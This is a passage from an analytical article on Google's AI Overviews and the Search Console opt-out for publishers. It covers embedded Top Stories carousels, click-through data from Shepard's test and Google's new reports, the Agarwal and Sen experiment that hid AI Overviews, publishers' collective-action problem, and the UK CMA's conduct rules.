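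Google would most likely keep the embedded carousel and leave out the opted-out site. Google warns owners on the help page that other sites' content "will still be available in those features". A carousel contains articles from several publishers, so moving the whole row whenever one of them had opted out would let a single newspaper change the page for its competitors and for every reader. It would be much simpler for Google to replace that newspaper's article with the next one.

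Google might bring back the standalone carousel if many publishers opted out. If only five local papers had covered a court case and four of them had opted out, Google would have one article left for the embedded carousel, and might prefer a standalone carousel with all five. A site could therefore lose less by opting out as more of its competitors do the same, at least on stories that few publishers cover. On a big national story, Google would still have plenty of other articles to choose from.

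A standalone carousel wouldn't fully replace the lost position. It appears below the AI Overview, as Tobitt notes, so readers have to scroll down to see it. Shehata said in July that there was no data comparing click-through rates for the two positions, so it's hard to say how much worse the lower one is.

Google could also show both carousels, one inside the AI Overview for sites that haven't opted out and one below it for all sites. NewzDash never saw both on one page, but it collected its data when only some sites could opt out and few, if any, had. Google may not have needed a different layout yet.

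Google could bring back a standalone carousel on some searches and not others. If it did so on one in five of the 155 searches, the site would recover 31 placements and lose the other 124.

An entertainment site could lose more than twice as many placements. At the US entertainment rate of 35.05%, about 350 of its 1,000 carousels would be inside AI Overviews. If Google kept those carousels but left the site out, the site would have about 650 placements left. At the UK rate of 31.52%, it would lose about 315 and keep about 685.

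All these calculations assume that the site's searches resemble the ones NewzDash tracked. A US magazine that gets half its placements from entertainment and half from health would have about 183 embedded placements, because the health half would contribute only eight. The device may matter too, since the spokesperson's confirmation covered only mobile users. A site whose readers mostly search on desktop may have had fewer embedded placements to lose.

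The sums also depend on Google choosing the site equally often for both kinds of carousel, which it may not do. In both of Press Gazette's test searches, the most visible links in the embedded carousel came from the BBC and *The Guardian*. Two searches are far too few to show that Google prefers large publishers there, but if it does, a small site would have fewer than 155 embedded placements and a large one would have more. Shehata advises publishers to check whether the mix of sites differs between the two kinds of carousel before they decide.

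### What has emerged since July

The possible loss of Top Stories placements was still unconfirmed on 1 December, according to Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. Google could have settled the question when it added a note to the help page on finishing the worldwide rollout on 31 August, when it announced the wider expansion of the carousels on 15 October, or when it added click data to its AI reports on 1 December.

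NewzDash has apparently not published the test it promised either. In July, Shehata wrote that the firm would check whether opted-out publishers disappear from embedded carousels while remaining eligible for standalone ones. It would have had few sites to study then, but any site can now opt out. A site's choice is still private in its Search Console settings, so a tracking firm can see that a newspaper is missing from a carousel but has to ask the newspaper whether and when it opted out.

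Wilson-Beales points out that Google's help pages don't explain whether Search Console's AI report counts the headline links in an embedded carousel. If it does, Google treats those links as part of the AI feature. That would make Shehata's inference much stronger, because Google tells excluded sites that they will receive no impressions from its AI features.

A publisher could check for this without opting out. It would need to find an article that appeared in an embedded carousel but that Google's AI did not cite as a source, then see whether the report recorded any AI impressions for it. A few impressions would prove little, because the AI might have cited the article in answers to other searches that the publisher never saw. Thousands of impressions on the one day the article was in a carousel on a major story, with hardly any before or after, would be good evidence that Google counts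 appearances in the carousel as AI impressions.

### A test that would answer the question

A publisher could test the opt-out on one section of its site. Suppose an entertainment site keeps its film and television articles in separate folders. It registers both folders in Search Console, sets film to "exclude" and leaves television on "include". Entertainment suits this test because embedded carousels are common there, and the two sections are similar enough to compare. The publisher should also check that no smaller folder inside the film section has its own setting.

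For two weeks before the change, the publisher would record searches on trending film and television stories it had recently covered. It would pair each film search with a television search that was about equally popular and made at about the same time. All the searches should come from the same kind of phone in the same country, with no preferred sources selected, because these can change which headlines appear.

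For each search, the publisher would save a screenshot and note whether there was an AI Overview, where the Top Stories carousel was and which sites were in it. The publisher would have to swipe through the whole carousel, since some headlines may be off the screen. Wilson-Beales suggests a smaller version of this log for publishers that want to know where their AI clicks come from. Search Console can't replace the screenshots as long as it's unclear whether its AI report counts the carousel.

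The publisher would then exclude the film section and continue for four weeks. Since some pages take longer than others to drop out, it would be safest to ignore the first week and count only film articles published after the change. After four weeks, the publisher would swap the settings, excluding television and including film. If the opt-out works as Shehata expects, film articles should return to the embedded carousels and television articles should disappear from them. A change in how highly Google ranks the site's articles overall would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

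This part of the test wouldn't need many searches, because if Shehata's inference is right, the excluded section will never appear in an embedded carousel. If film articles were in 40% of the embedded carousels recorded before the change, and the opt-out had no effect, the chance of their missing 20 independent carousels in a row would be 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. At the US entertainment rate, the publisher would find 20 embedded carousels in about 57 searches that show Top Stories. A section that had been in only 10% of embedded carousels would need more carousels, because it would miss 20 in a row by chance about 12% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

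The searches need to cover different stories. Ten searches about the same film premiere might all return the same carousel, so they should count as roughly one observation.

Proving Shehata wrong would take even less evidence. A single screenshot of a film article in an embedded carousel would show that the opt-out doesn't always remove a site, provided the article was published well after the change and the publisher had checked its settings. Several such screenshots would show that Google treats the carousel as an exception.

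Film articles should also appear in the standalone carousels about as often as before, relative to television articles. If they became much rarer there too, the opt-out would be harming the site more than Shehata claimed, and Google's assurance about other parts of Search would be in doubt.

The publisher would find it harder to tell whether Google changes the layout, because nobody can see the page Google would have shown if the site had not opted out. The publisher would have to compare how often the carousel is embedded on film searches and on television searches. Suppose the rate is normally 35% for both, and the site normally appears in 40% of embedded carousels. If Google replaced every embedded carousel that would have included the site with a standalone one, the rate on film searches would fall to 21%. The publisher would need about 160 searches in each section to have a good chance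 of detecting that difference, and many more if Google replaced only some of those carousels.

Even then, the result would come from a time when most competitors had probably not opted out. If Google brings back the standalone carousel only when it runs short of other publishers' articles, one site's test on popular film stories would not detect this. Several local papers that cover the same stories could test for it by opting out together.

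A better test should be possible once Google offers controls for individual pages, which the UK regulator requires by March 2027. A newsroom could then exclude a random half of its new articles from the AI features. With enough articles, the two groups would be similar in subject, quality and timing, so the newsroom would no longer have to find a second section that resembles the first.

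## How many clicks are at stake?

Nobody has published a count of the clicks a news site gets from embedded carousels, so the number it would lose without that placement is still a guess. The evidence on Google's AI features as a whole is better. One site that opted out for four weeks estimated that these features had supplied about a fifth of its clicks from Google Search. Publishers can now look up their own figures.

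### One site's 28 days without AI features

Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, opted his site out after the control became available worldwide, and opted back in 28 days later. Before the test, Google showed the site's links in its AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of the site's search impressions. These impressions fell to zero after he opted out, and recovered almost as quickly once he opted back in.

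Search Console did not yet separate AI clicks from other clicks, so Shepard estimated the AI links' click-through rate by comparing the site's total clicks with and without the AI features. He estimated a rate of about 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with around 0.4% for the site overall. On these figures, the AI features supplied about 21% of the site's search clicks from a tenth of its impressions.

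The arithmetic is sound. Links with 10% of the impressions and 2.25 times the average click-through rate (0.9 ÷ 0.4) should supply 22.5% of the clicks, and rounding easily explains the difference from 21%. But the article's summary range of 20–23% understates the uncertainty. The AI share would be 17.5% at a click-through rate of 0.7% and 27.5% at 1.1%.

Shepard also found that the site's ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks while it appeared in the AI features, and that the effect was strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility. He calls this a "halo effect" and suspects that people trust a site more when they see it twice. Including these extra clicks brings the total to 23%.

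This second finding is much less certain, and Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, called the lift only "possible". The rounded figures imply that the site got roughly 30 search clicks a day, about 23 of them from ordinary listings. That is around 650 ordinary clicks in 28 days, so a 2.3% lift would add about 15. The 28-day total would typically vary by about 25 clicks through chance alone.

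The pattern across pages doesn't establish that the ordinary listings got a boost. Shepard couldn't see which clicks came from AI links. If those links had a true click-through rate a little above 0.9%, the extra clicks would have looked like such a boost, and pages with the most AI links would have had the most extra clicks.

The main estimate rests on more clicks, about 190 over the four weeks, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so shifts in demand, changes to Google's rankings or new pages from competitors could also have changed the site's clicks that month. A similar group of pages that stayed in the AI features throughout would have helped to separate these causes from the opt-out.

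The result is also hard to apply to a newspaper. Shepard warns that AI visibility varies widely between publishers and that he had worked to get his site cited in AI answers, which may have raised its share. His site doesn't publish news, so its AI clicks presumably came from source links rather than carousel headlines. Its readers may also behave differently from news readers. Someone fixing a website problem may need the full instructions, while someone looking for a court verdict may find it in the first line of the AI Overview.

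### Google's new click reports

Google has included clicks in Search Console's AI reports since 1 December, so publishers no longer need to opt out to estimate their AI clicks. The CMA had set a legal deadline for this change. The report for Search combines AI Overviews and AI Mode.

*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the definitions of clicks and impressions. Google counts a click when someone goes to the site from a generative AI feature, and an impression when someone is shown links to the site in such a feature. It groups searches by topic, into what it calls query groups, rather than listing them individually, because many are unique and could compromise people's privacy.

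The same clicks can produce very different click-through rates, depending on how Google counts impressions. Google explained its rules on a help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, when it launched the reports in June. If an AI feature shows several links to one site, Google counts one impression in the site's total but one for each page in the table of pages. Suppose an AI Overview links to three of a newspaper's articles and a reader clicks on one. The newspaper's click-through rate is 100%, while the average for its three pages is 33%. An editor who compared a page's rate with the site's would therefore tend to think the page was doing badly.

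Along with the new data, Google said that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. It also said that 50% of sites with daily impressions in those features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

Google's Nick Fox had already given the weekly figure in July. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check it. Even if it is right, a worldwide total reveals little about any one newspaper.

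The 50% figure is more useful, but if half of the sites do better in AI features, the other half do no better or do worse. Google seems to count each site once, so a hobby blog has the same weight as a national newspaper. Google gave no separate figure for news and didn't say how large the differences were.

A site's AI click-through rate can exceed its overall rate simply because the overall rate is low. Google may show a site thousands of times far down the results, where few people click, which lowers the average. Many people find a well-known newspaper by searching for its name, and most of them probably click on it, which raises the average. If both had an AI click-through rate of 0.9%, a site with an overall rate of 0.4% would be in Google's successful half and a newspaper with an overall rate of 3% would not.

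Site owners' figures from the first week were mixed. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found that some reported lower click-through rates in AI features than in normal search, some the same and some higher. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, wrote that AI features had the higher rate on most of the sites of his web agency's small-business clients. But Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported a check of ten sites in which the AI rate was less than half the web search rate.

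These results can all be correct. Suppose nine small sites each have 1,000 AI impressions and a higher click-through rate there than in ordinary search, while one large site has a million AI impressions and a much lower rate. Most of the sites do better in AI features, but the large site determines the combined rate because it has almost all the impressions. A publisher learns more from its own report than from either kind of average.

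### What publishers' figures show

The most relevant early analysis for news is by Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers. He looked at the new reports for a group of websites, and most of them had a lower click-through rate in Google's AI features than in Search overall. He didn't conclude that Google was wrong, because his sites were not a fair sample of the web. He did not publish how many sites he looked at or their individual figures.

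AI features brought "a noticeable minority" of web clicks on the typical site. The phrase is vague but consistent with a share like the one on Shepard's site.

AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods he compared, while the click-through rate fell on most of them. The sites where the rate fell may still have gotten more AI clicks. If a site goes from 10,000 impressions at 1% to 20,000 at 0.7%, its clicks rise from 100 to 140. But a publisher that looked only at impressions would think its AI traffic had doubled.

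SearchPilot, which tests how changes to web pages affect search traffic, found a similar gap between visibility and visits. Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* that most of the page changes that moved AI impressions had no clear effect on visits from unpaid search results.

The tests don't contradict Shepard, who removed all of his site's AI links at once. Suppose AI features supply 20% of a site's clicks and a change to its pages raises its AI impressions by a fifth. Even if people click the new links as often as the old ones, total clicks rise by only 4%, which normal variation can easily hide. The tests are mainly a reason for sites not to put a value on AI impressions until they know how many clicks those impressions bring.

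Recent articles did better than older ones on the two sites where Wilson-Beales compared them. Recent articles also had a higher click-through rate in those sites' overall Search figures, so the difference may have more to do with news than with AI. Older articles still brought a useful share of the AI clicks, and a newspaper that considers only current news when deciding whether to opt out could overlook those readers.

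### Clicks on the embedded carousel

None of these figures separately measures clicks from the placement Shehata wrote about, because it is still unclear whether Google counts clicks on embedded headlines as AI clicks. Wilson-Beales calls this the biggest gap in the report. He suggests that some of the better click-through rates could be "Top Stories clicks under another name".

Google's definitions suggest that the headlines count, because they are links to a site shown in a generative AI feature. Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* weakly supports this reading, as it lists a link "embedded in a carousel" as an example of something that can count as an impression. But that page is about Discover, and Google has written nothing comparable about Top Stories in Search.

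How a publisher should read its AI click total depends on whether Google includes clicks on embedded headlines. Suppose a newspaper gets 600 clicks a month from source links in AI Overviews and 400 from embedded headlines, and expects to lose both by opting out. If Google counts both, the report shows the correct total of 1,000. If Google leaves out the headlines, the report shows 600, and the newspaper would underestimate its potential loss by 40%.

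The new reports also don't compare clicks on embedded and standalone carousels, so there is still no data on which gets more. Shehata thinks an embedded carousel probably attracts more clicks than a standalone one below a long AI Overview, because readers reach it sooner. But the text above the headlines could reduce clicks if it tells readers all they wanted to know. In Press Gazette's example, that text was only an introductory sentence, which would leave most readers with a reason to click.

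The table shows the estimated clicks at stake, based on NewzDash's July rates for the US and the assumption that each carousel appears on equally popular searches.

| Clicks per embedded placement, compared with a standalone one | Share of Top Stories clicks that come from embedded carousels, all categories | The same share for entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 8.4% | 21.2% |
| The same | 15.5% | 35.1% |
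| Twice as many | 26.8% | 51.9% |

Under these assumptions, an entertainment site could lose between a fifth and a half of its Top Stories clicks on trending searches. A health site would lose close to none under any of them.

### Clicks exposed and clicks lost

Google's AI reports show the clicks a publisher puts at risk by opting out, but it could lose fewer or more than that. Wilson-Beales points out that some people who now click on an AI link might find the same site through the ordinary results instead.

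Suppose 100 people a day reach a newspaper through AI links, and it opts out. All 100 clicks are at stake, but if 30 of those people scroll down and click on its ordinary listing, the newspaper loses only 70. If there is also a halo effect, and its ordinary listings lose five clicks because people no longer see its name twice, the loss is 75.

The number of readers who come back probably depends on what else is on the page. In one example from Shepard, his site had three links in the AI answer and the top ordinary result, and it kept the top result after opting out. A reader who wanted that site could still find it easily. A local paper that had a headline in the embedded carousel but ranked twentieth in the ordinary results would recover very few of its clicks. It would recover more if Google responded by showing a standalone carousel.

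Shepard's test and Google's reports therefore measure different things. His estimate came from the fall in the site's total clicks, which leaves out anyone who switched from an AI link to the ordinary listing, so it is closer to a measure of lost clicks. If the site's new AI report shows a click-through rate well above 0.9% for similar searches, one explanation would be that some readers reached the site another way during those 28 days.

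The test with film and television sections could also provide both numbers. Suppose the film section gets 10,000 search clicks a month, 1,500 of them from AI features. It opts out and falls to 9,000, while the television section stays level. The film section lost 1,000 clicks out of the 1,500 exposed, so it kept a third of them. The new click data let the publisher record the exposed clicks before it changes the setting. For now, it would have to do this by hand, since other software cannot yet collect the AI figures from Search Console, according to Wilson-Beales.

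A publisher may also hope to win back readers who get their answer from the AI Overview without clicking anything, and who therefore aren't counted in its AI clicks. Search Engine Journal covered a randomised experiment in which researchers hid AI Overviews from some searchers. That differs from a single site opting out, which leaves the AI Overview on the page.

### Discover could matter more than Top Stories

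In July, Shehata warned that the largest risk of opting out might be to traffic from Discover, not from search results. He wrote that for many of the publishers NewzDash works with, Discover represents "70% or more of their Google traffic". The share may well be lower elsewhere, because these publishers are not a random sample and Shehata sells analytics for Discover.

The 70% share covers all of Discover, including the ordinary article cards that the opt-out doesn't affect. The opt-out puts at risk only the clicks from AI summaries and from groups of related stories that Google assembles with AI.

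Those features seem to bring in few readers for how often they are seen. For most of the publisher sites Wilson-Beales checked, AI features accounted for a large share of visibility in Discover but a much smaller share of clicks. One site got almost no AI traffic there. The gap between visibility and clicks was much wider in Discover than in Search.

Google counts a Discover impression only when the link comes into view, and only once per session, so neither unseen links nor repeat views can explain the low click rate. Wilson-Beales offers two explanations. The AI features may tell people enough that they move on without visiting the site, or Google may be using them for stories that would have drawn few clicks anyway. Publishers may be losing readers to the AI features if the first is right, but have little to gain or lose from them if the second is. It isn't possible to tell from the report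 which explanation is correct.

The AI share of Discover traffic is also hard to calculate exactly. The main totals for Search include the AI figures, but it's unclear from Google's help pages whether the main Discover totals do, so Wilson-Beales advises publishers not to add the AI figures to the Discover totals or subtract them.

Even if AI features supplied only a small share of a site's Discover clicks, though, they could bring in more clicks than the embedded carousels. Suppose a US publisher gets a million clicks a month from Google, including 700,000 from Discover and 100,000 from Top Stories on trending searches. If people click equally often on both kinds of carousel, about 15,500 clicks come from embedded carousels, or 1.6% of the publisher's Google traffic. AI features would match that by supplying 2.2% of its Discover clicks. At 5%, they would supply 35,000 clicks, more than twice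 as many as the embedded carousels.

Clicks from Discover are also at risk, and Google has not explained what readers see there when a site has opted out. They might see the same article as an ordinary card, and the publisher could then lose few clicks or even gain some. Or they might see an AI summary that links to the publisher's competitors. The publisher can't avoid this risk by opting out only in Search.

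## Can a site win readers back by opting out?

A site that opts out alone is unlikely to win back many readers, because Google can still write the AI Overview from other sites. In a randomised experiment, people clicked through to websites much more often when no AI Overview appeared, but one publisher can rarely make that happen. The main exception is a publisher with material that Google can't find anywhere else.

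### The experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how AI Overviews affect clicks by hiding the Overviews from some people. They built a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could change a results page as it loaded. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the US used it for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

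Google produced an AI Overview on about 41% of searches, according to PPC Land, which covered the June revision of the paper. On those searches, people who saw the AI Overview made 0.37 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.62 for people who had it hidden. With the AI Overview shown, 73% of searches led to no such clicks, compared with 54% when it was hidden.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that showing an AI Overview reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. Compared with the group shown AI Overviews, hiding them therefore raised clicks by about two-thirds and cut searches without a click by about a quarter.

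The result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of traffic before and after Google launched AI Overviews, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw them. On searches where Google showed no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. The researchers also swapped the groups after two weeks and got consistent results, as Sen explained in Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

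People who had the AI Overviews hidden were just as satisfied with Google, and found information just as easily, as people who saw them. But these findings come from a survey at the end of the study, and Agarwal told Seufert that participants might have forgotten small gains in convenience by then.

Even removing every AI Overview had a fairly modest effect on total traffic, since most searches didn't have one. In the April draft, clicks across all searches rose from 0.52 to 0.64 per search, or about 23%.

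The experiment is also a limited guide to news. It covered only desktop computers, and the researchers did not report separate results for news searches. It ended in February, four months before Google began embedding Top Stories carousels in AI Overviews. Overviews with these carousels may take fewer clicks from publishers than the ones in the study.

### Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better

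Google argues that AI Overviews mostly remove clicks that were worth little. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from unpaid results were "relatively stable" from one year to the next. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly go back. In April 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, she said that AI Overviews were reducing "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page for one fact and leaves.

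If that were the whole explanation, hiding AI Overviews should have brought back many poor visits. If a tenth of the 37 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview were bounces, and all 25 extra clicks without one were too, the bounce rate would have risen from 10% to 46%. But Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. The clicks that publishers lose to AI Overviews therefore seem about as good as the ones they keep.

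Reid's claim about total clicks could still be true. She says AI makes people search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. The experiment found no change in how often people searched, but two weeks may be too short for habits to change. Google published no data with the claim, so outsiders can't check it.

The experiment also can't show whether links inside AI Overviews bring better visitors than ordinary results do. Sen told Seufert that only 7% or 8% of clicks came from those links, too few to study closely. Sen added that Google might be measuring something the extension couldn't track, such as purchases.

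If Google is right on both points, a publisher has little reason to opt out, because it would win back few valuable readers and give up some of its best ones. If the experiment is right, the lost readers are worth having, but opting out won't necessarily bring them back.

### One site leaving compared with all of them

Suppose five newspapers cover a court case, and searches about it would produce 100 clicks without an AI Overview. Based on the experiment, they would produce about 60 with one. About five of those (8%) would come from links in the AI Overview, and the other 55 from ordinary results. If the newspapers split the clicks equally, each would get 11 from ordinary results and one from the AI Overview.

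| What the newspapers do | Clicks for each newspaper that opts out | Clicks for each newspaper that stays | Total for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five stay | – | 12 | 60 |
| One opts out | 11 | 12.25 | 60 |
| Four opt out | 11 | 16 | 60 |
| All five opt out, and Google shows no AI Overview | 20 | – | 100 |
| All five opt out, and Google uses other sources | 11 | – | 55 |

A newspaper that opts out alone loses one click to its competitors and gains none back, because the AI Overview still appears and answers most people's questions. If all five newspapers opted out together and the AI Overview disappeared, each would gain eight clicks. The experiment measured this second situation, so its results don't show what one site would gain by opting out alone.

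If every site opted out, the newspaper that ranks first would benefit most. When an AI Overview was at the top of the page, hiding it raised clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.12 to 0.23 per search, a much larger increase than for any other position.

A site that opts out alone may also lose more than one click in 12. Agarwal and Sen describe the 8% as a share of "all clicks". If that total includes clicks from searches without an AI Overview, which made up more than two-thirds of the control group's clicks, the share on pages with an AI Overview would be about 26%. Each newspaper would then lose three of its 12 clicks by opting out.

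The lower figure fits better with *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing data from 900 people in the US. It found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. The 8% share implies about three clicks per 100 searches, while the 26% share implies nearly ten. An embedded carousel would probably raise the click rate, though, because it adds prominent links.

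### Why publishers struggle to leave together

The five newspapers have a collective-action problem because they would all be better off if everyone left, but each loses by going first. In the table, the first four to leave get no benefit until the fifth follows. The fifth would want to follow because its clicks would rise from 16 to 20. So the newspapers could succeed if each trusted the others to leave.

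The five newspapers would find it harder to all leave the AI Overview if AI links supplied 26% of the clicks. The last one still in it would get about 24 clicks, compared with 20 if it left too. Even if all five left, each would be tempted to return and collect all the AI clicks.

A single other source, such as a broadcaster, a court's press release or a sixth newspaper, could also give Google enough for an AI Overview about the case. The five newspapers would then have given up their AI clicks for nothing. On a national story with dozens of publishers, getting every one to opt out is practically impossible.

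The default also matters, because under an opt-in system every site would start outside the AI features and publishers wouldn't need to organise a departure. With the numbers in the table, no newspaper would want to join first, because it would fall from 20 clicks to 16. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Morton, 2025) discusses remedies that include limited collective bargaining and an opt-in with detailed choices. Collective bargaining would address the problem directly, because publishers could threaten to leave as a group. Without legal permission, competitors who agreed to do that could be breaking competition law.

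Some evidence comes from publishers that individually blocked AI crawlers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that visits fell by about 7% at large news sites that did so. The fall also appeared in a panel that recorded only human browsing, although that estimate was less precise. Zhao and Berman suspect that people visited less because they no longer saw the publishers' names in chatbot answers. But the study covers the period before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and blocking crawlers differs from using the AI opt-out. The finding makes it look less likely that a site would gain readers by opting out on its own, but it is of little use for estimating the size of any gain.

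### Cohen and Davies's case against the opt-out

Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, argue that an opt-out doesn't address the main way AI Overviews harm competition, which is by keeping people on Google who would otherwise have visited publishers. An opt-out lets a publisher decide whether Google uses its work, but Google can still answer the question at the top of the page, so readers have no more reason to scroll down than before.

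They call opting out "commercial self-sabotage", because competitors that stay in still get links. They cite figures from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, which found that sites not cited in an AI Overview had a click-through rate just over a third that of cited sites. But the figures don't show that opting out would cause a drop that large, because Google tends to cite relevant pages, which people might have clicked on anyway. In Shepard's test, the site's ordinary listings lost only about 2% of their clicks, perhaps less.

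Their example of an investigative newspaper is more persuasive. In it, a newspaper that has opted out spends years uncovering wrongdoing by an elected official, and Google's AI Overview cites rivals that rewrote the story. The newspaper paid for the investigation but gets neither the credit nor the clicks from the Overview, and readers get a summary based on second-hand accounts. If this happens often, newspapers have less reason to pay for investigations.

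Cohen and Davies also warn that the summaries would draw on lopsided sources if publishers on one side of politics opted out more than those on the other. A government or a wealthy backer that cares about influence and not revenue could publish large amounts of material and leave it available to Google. This is speculation, since they give no evidence of such a pattern, but it follows from the fact that opting out hurts some publishers more than others.

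Davies disclosed in the article that he worked at Google as a software engineer from 2016 to 2022. That could reasonably raise doubts about his argument against a rule imposed on Google, but the article is hardly friendly to the company. Cohen and Davies suggest that regulators could order Google to withdraw AI Overviews. They also discuss licence fees, and say that an opt-in would be better than an opt-out if regulators insist on giving publishers a choice.

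They make one factual mistake, describing Google-Extended as a way to leave AI Overviews by giving up Google Search. Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from either one. The mistake doesn't damage their main argument, which depends on the AI Overview remaining on the page after a site leaves. The experiment supports that point, because clicks rose when the whole summary disappeared.

### The experimenters' own view

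Agarwal and Sen reach a similar conclusion in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They think the opt-out is valuable because publishers should have a say in how Google uses their work, but they say it may not solve the problem of lost traffic by itself. They add that a publisher is "unlikely to receive any traffic" from a page with an AI Overview, whether it opts in or out. That is an exaggeration, since people in their own experiment still made 37 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview.

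They also worry that appearing in AI Overviews could eventually help a site's ordinary ranking, so sites would lose more by opting out. That would be hard to reconcile with Google's promise about rankings and, in the UK, with the CMA's ban on penalising sites that opt out.

Agarwal and Sen are more interested in changing the search page, and suggest making source links much more prominent and paying attention to where the AI Overview appears. In their data, hiding AI Overviews at the very top raised clicks by 88%, while hiding ones lower down made no difference. This doesn't prove that moving an AI Overview down would restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and may have put it lower on searches where people would have clicked on a website anyway.

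Google's new embedded carousels are one example of more prominent links. Agarwal told Seufert that nobody yet knew their effect. If they send more readers to publishers, and Shehata is right about the opt-out, a news site that opts out will miss the part of the AI Overview most likely to help it.

The researchers see licensing as a partial solution. A fee could replace some advertising revenue, but a newspaper also needs visitors so it can find new subscribers and learn what its readers want. Large publishers could probably negotiate better fees than small ones, and both could come to depend on Google's money. Paying publishers for each citation wouldn't bring readers back either.

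### Reasons to opt out anyway

A newspaper may also have reasons to opt out that are unrelated to traffic. It may worry that Google will summarise a delicate investigation badly, or object on principle to supplying a product that competes with it. KGI (2026), a policy institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that the regulator's publisher rules were "an important tool" because Google had used its market position to limit publishers' choices. A publisher that values control over how Google uses its work might reasonably accept losing one click in 12.

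The CMA says the opt-out also gives publishers "stronger bargaining power", and SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* reports that the regulator expects this to help them negotiate content deals with Google. That makes sense, since a publisher can hardly charge for something Google can take without permission, but the right to refuse helps some publishers more than others. If one of the five newspapers in the example opted out, it would lose a click and Google would lose almost nothing, so Google has little reason to pay it to stay.

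A publisher with exclusive material is in a stronger position. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) cites research in which opt-outs did little harm to AI systems' general knowledge but made their answers worse in specialised fields when major publishers left. A trade journal with its own price data, or the only newspaper that sends a reporter to a local court, may be able to remove material Google can't replace. Google might then show no AI Overview, or one so poor that people look for the original.

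Suppose a newspaper that opts out loses 8% of its clicks on ordinary stories in searches with an AI Overview, but gets two-thirds more clicks on exclusives because Google can't summarise them from another source. It would gain clicks overall if exclusives had supplied more than about 11% of its clicks from those searches. If opting out lost it 26% of clicks on ordinary stories instead, because AI links had supplied that share, exclusives would need to supply about 28%. Few general newspapers are likely to reach even 11%, because rivals can rewrite most exclusives within hours. Analysis, reviews and original data are harder to copy than a single fact.

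Reid draws the opposite conclusion from distinctive work. In a June interview summarised by Search Engine Roundtable, she said an AI Overview is no substitute for a ten-minute article and that publishers get more clicks when they produce what they do best. If she is right, a newspaper with good exclusives could stay in the AI features and still attract readers who want the full story.

The choice also depends on how else a publisher earns money. In Peyronnet's model, a publisher of quality θ (from 0 to 1) earns r(1 − e)θ if it stays open to an AI search engine, where r is its search revenue per unit of quality and e is the share of the value that the search engine keeps. If it leaves, it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the revenue per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and κ is a fixed cost of leaving.

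Suppose r is 1, e is 0.6, ω is 0.8 and κ is 0.2. A publisher of quality 0.9 earns 0.36 by staying and 0.52 by leaving, while one of quality 0.3 earns 0.12 by staying and 0.04 by leaving. The best publishers therefore leave first, because better work earns more elsewhere and the cost of leaving is the same for everyone.

In Peyronnet's model, a publisher that leaves blocks the search engine's crawler and gives up its search traffic, which is a bigger step than using Google's opt-out. But in both cases, a publisher can benefit without winning back any readers from Google, if subscribers or licensees will pay more for work that Google's AI can't use.

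## What does UK competition law require of Google?

UK competition law requires Google to let websites keep their content out of its AI search features, and forbids it to penalise them elsewhere in Search for doing so. That ban probably doesn't protect a site's place in a carousel embedded in an AI feature, because it applies only outside those features. Publishers have a better argument under another part of the same rules, but the CMA hasn't said whether it accepts that argument.

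### From designation to final rule

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, which broadly means that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on the firm. It designated Google for general search on 10 October 2025, and the designation lasts five years unless the CMA extends or revokes it.

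On 28 January 2026 the CMA put its first proposals out for consultation. *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) says publishers should have "a meaningful choice" over how Google uses their content in AI responses. It also calls for Google to be more open about that use and to credit its sources properly.

The CMA changed the rule in several ways after reading the responses, as it explains in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The January draft didn't let publishers stop Google from using their pages to fine-tune (further train) the models that write its search answers. Publishers warned that Google could fine-tune its models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding, so the CMA extended the rule to cover fine-tuning. It also made control over single pages part of the binding rule, although Google had objected that this would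 mean constantly recrawling the web.

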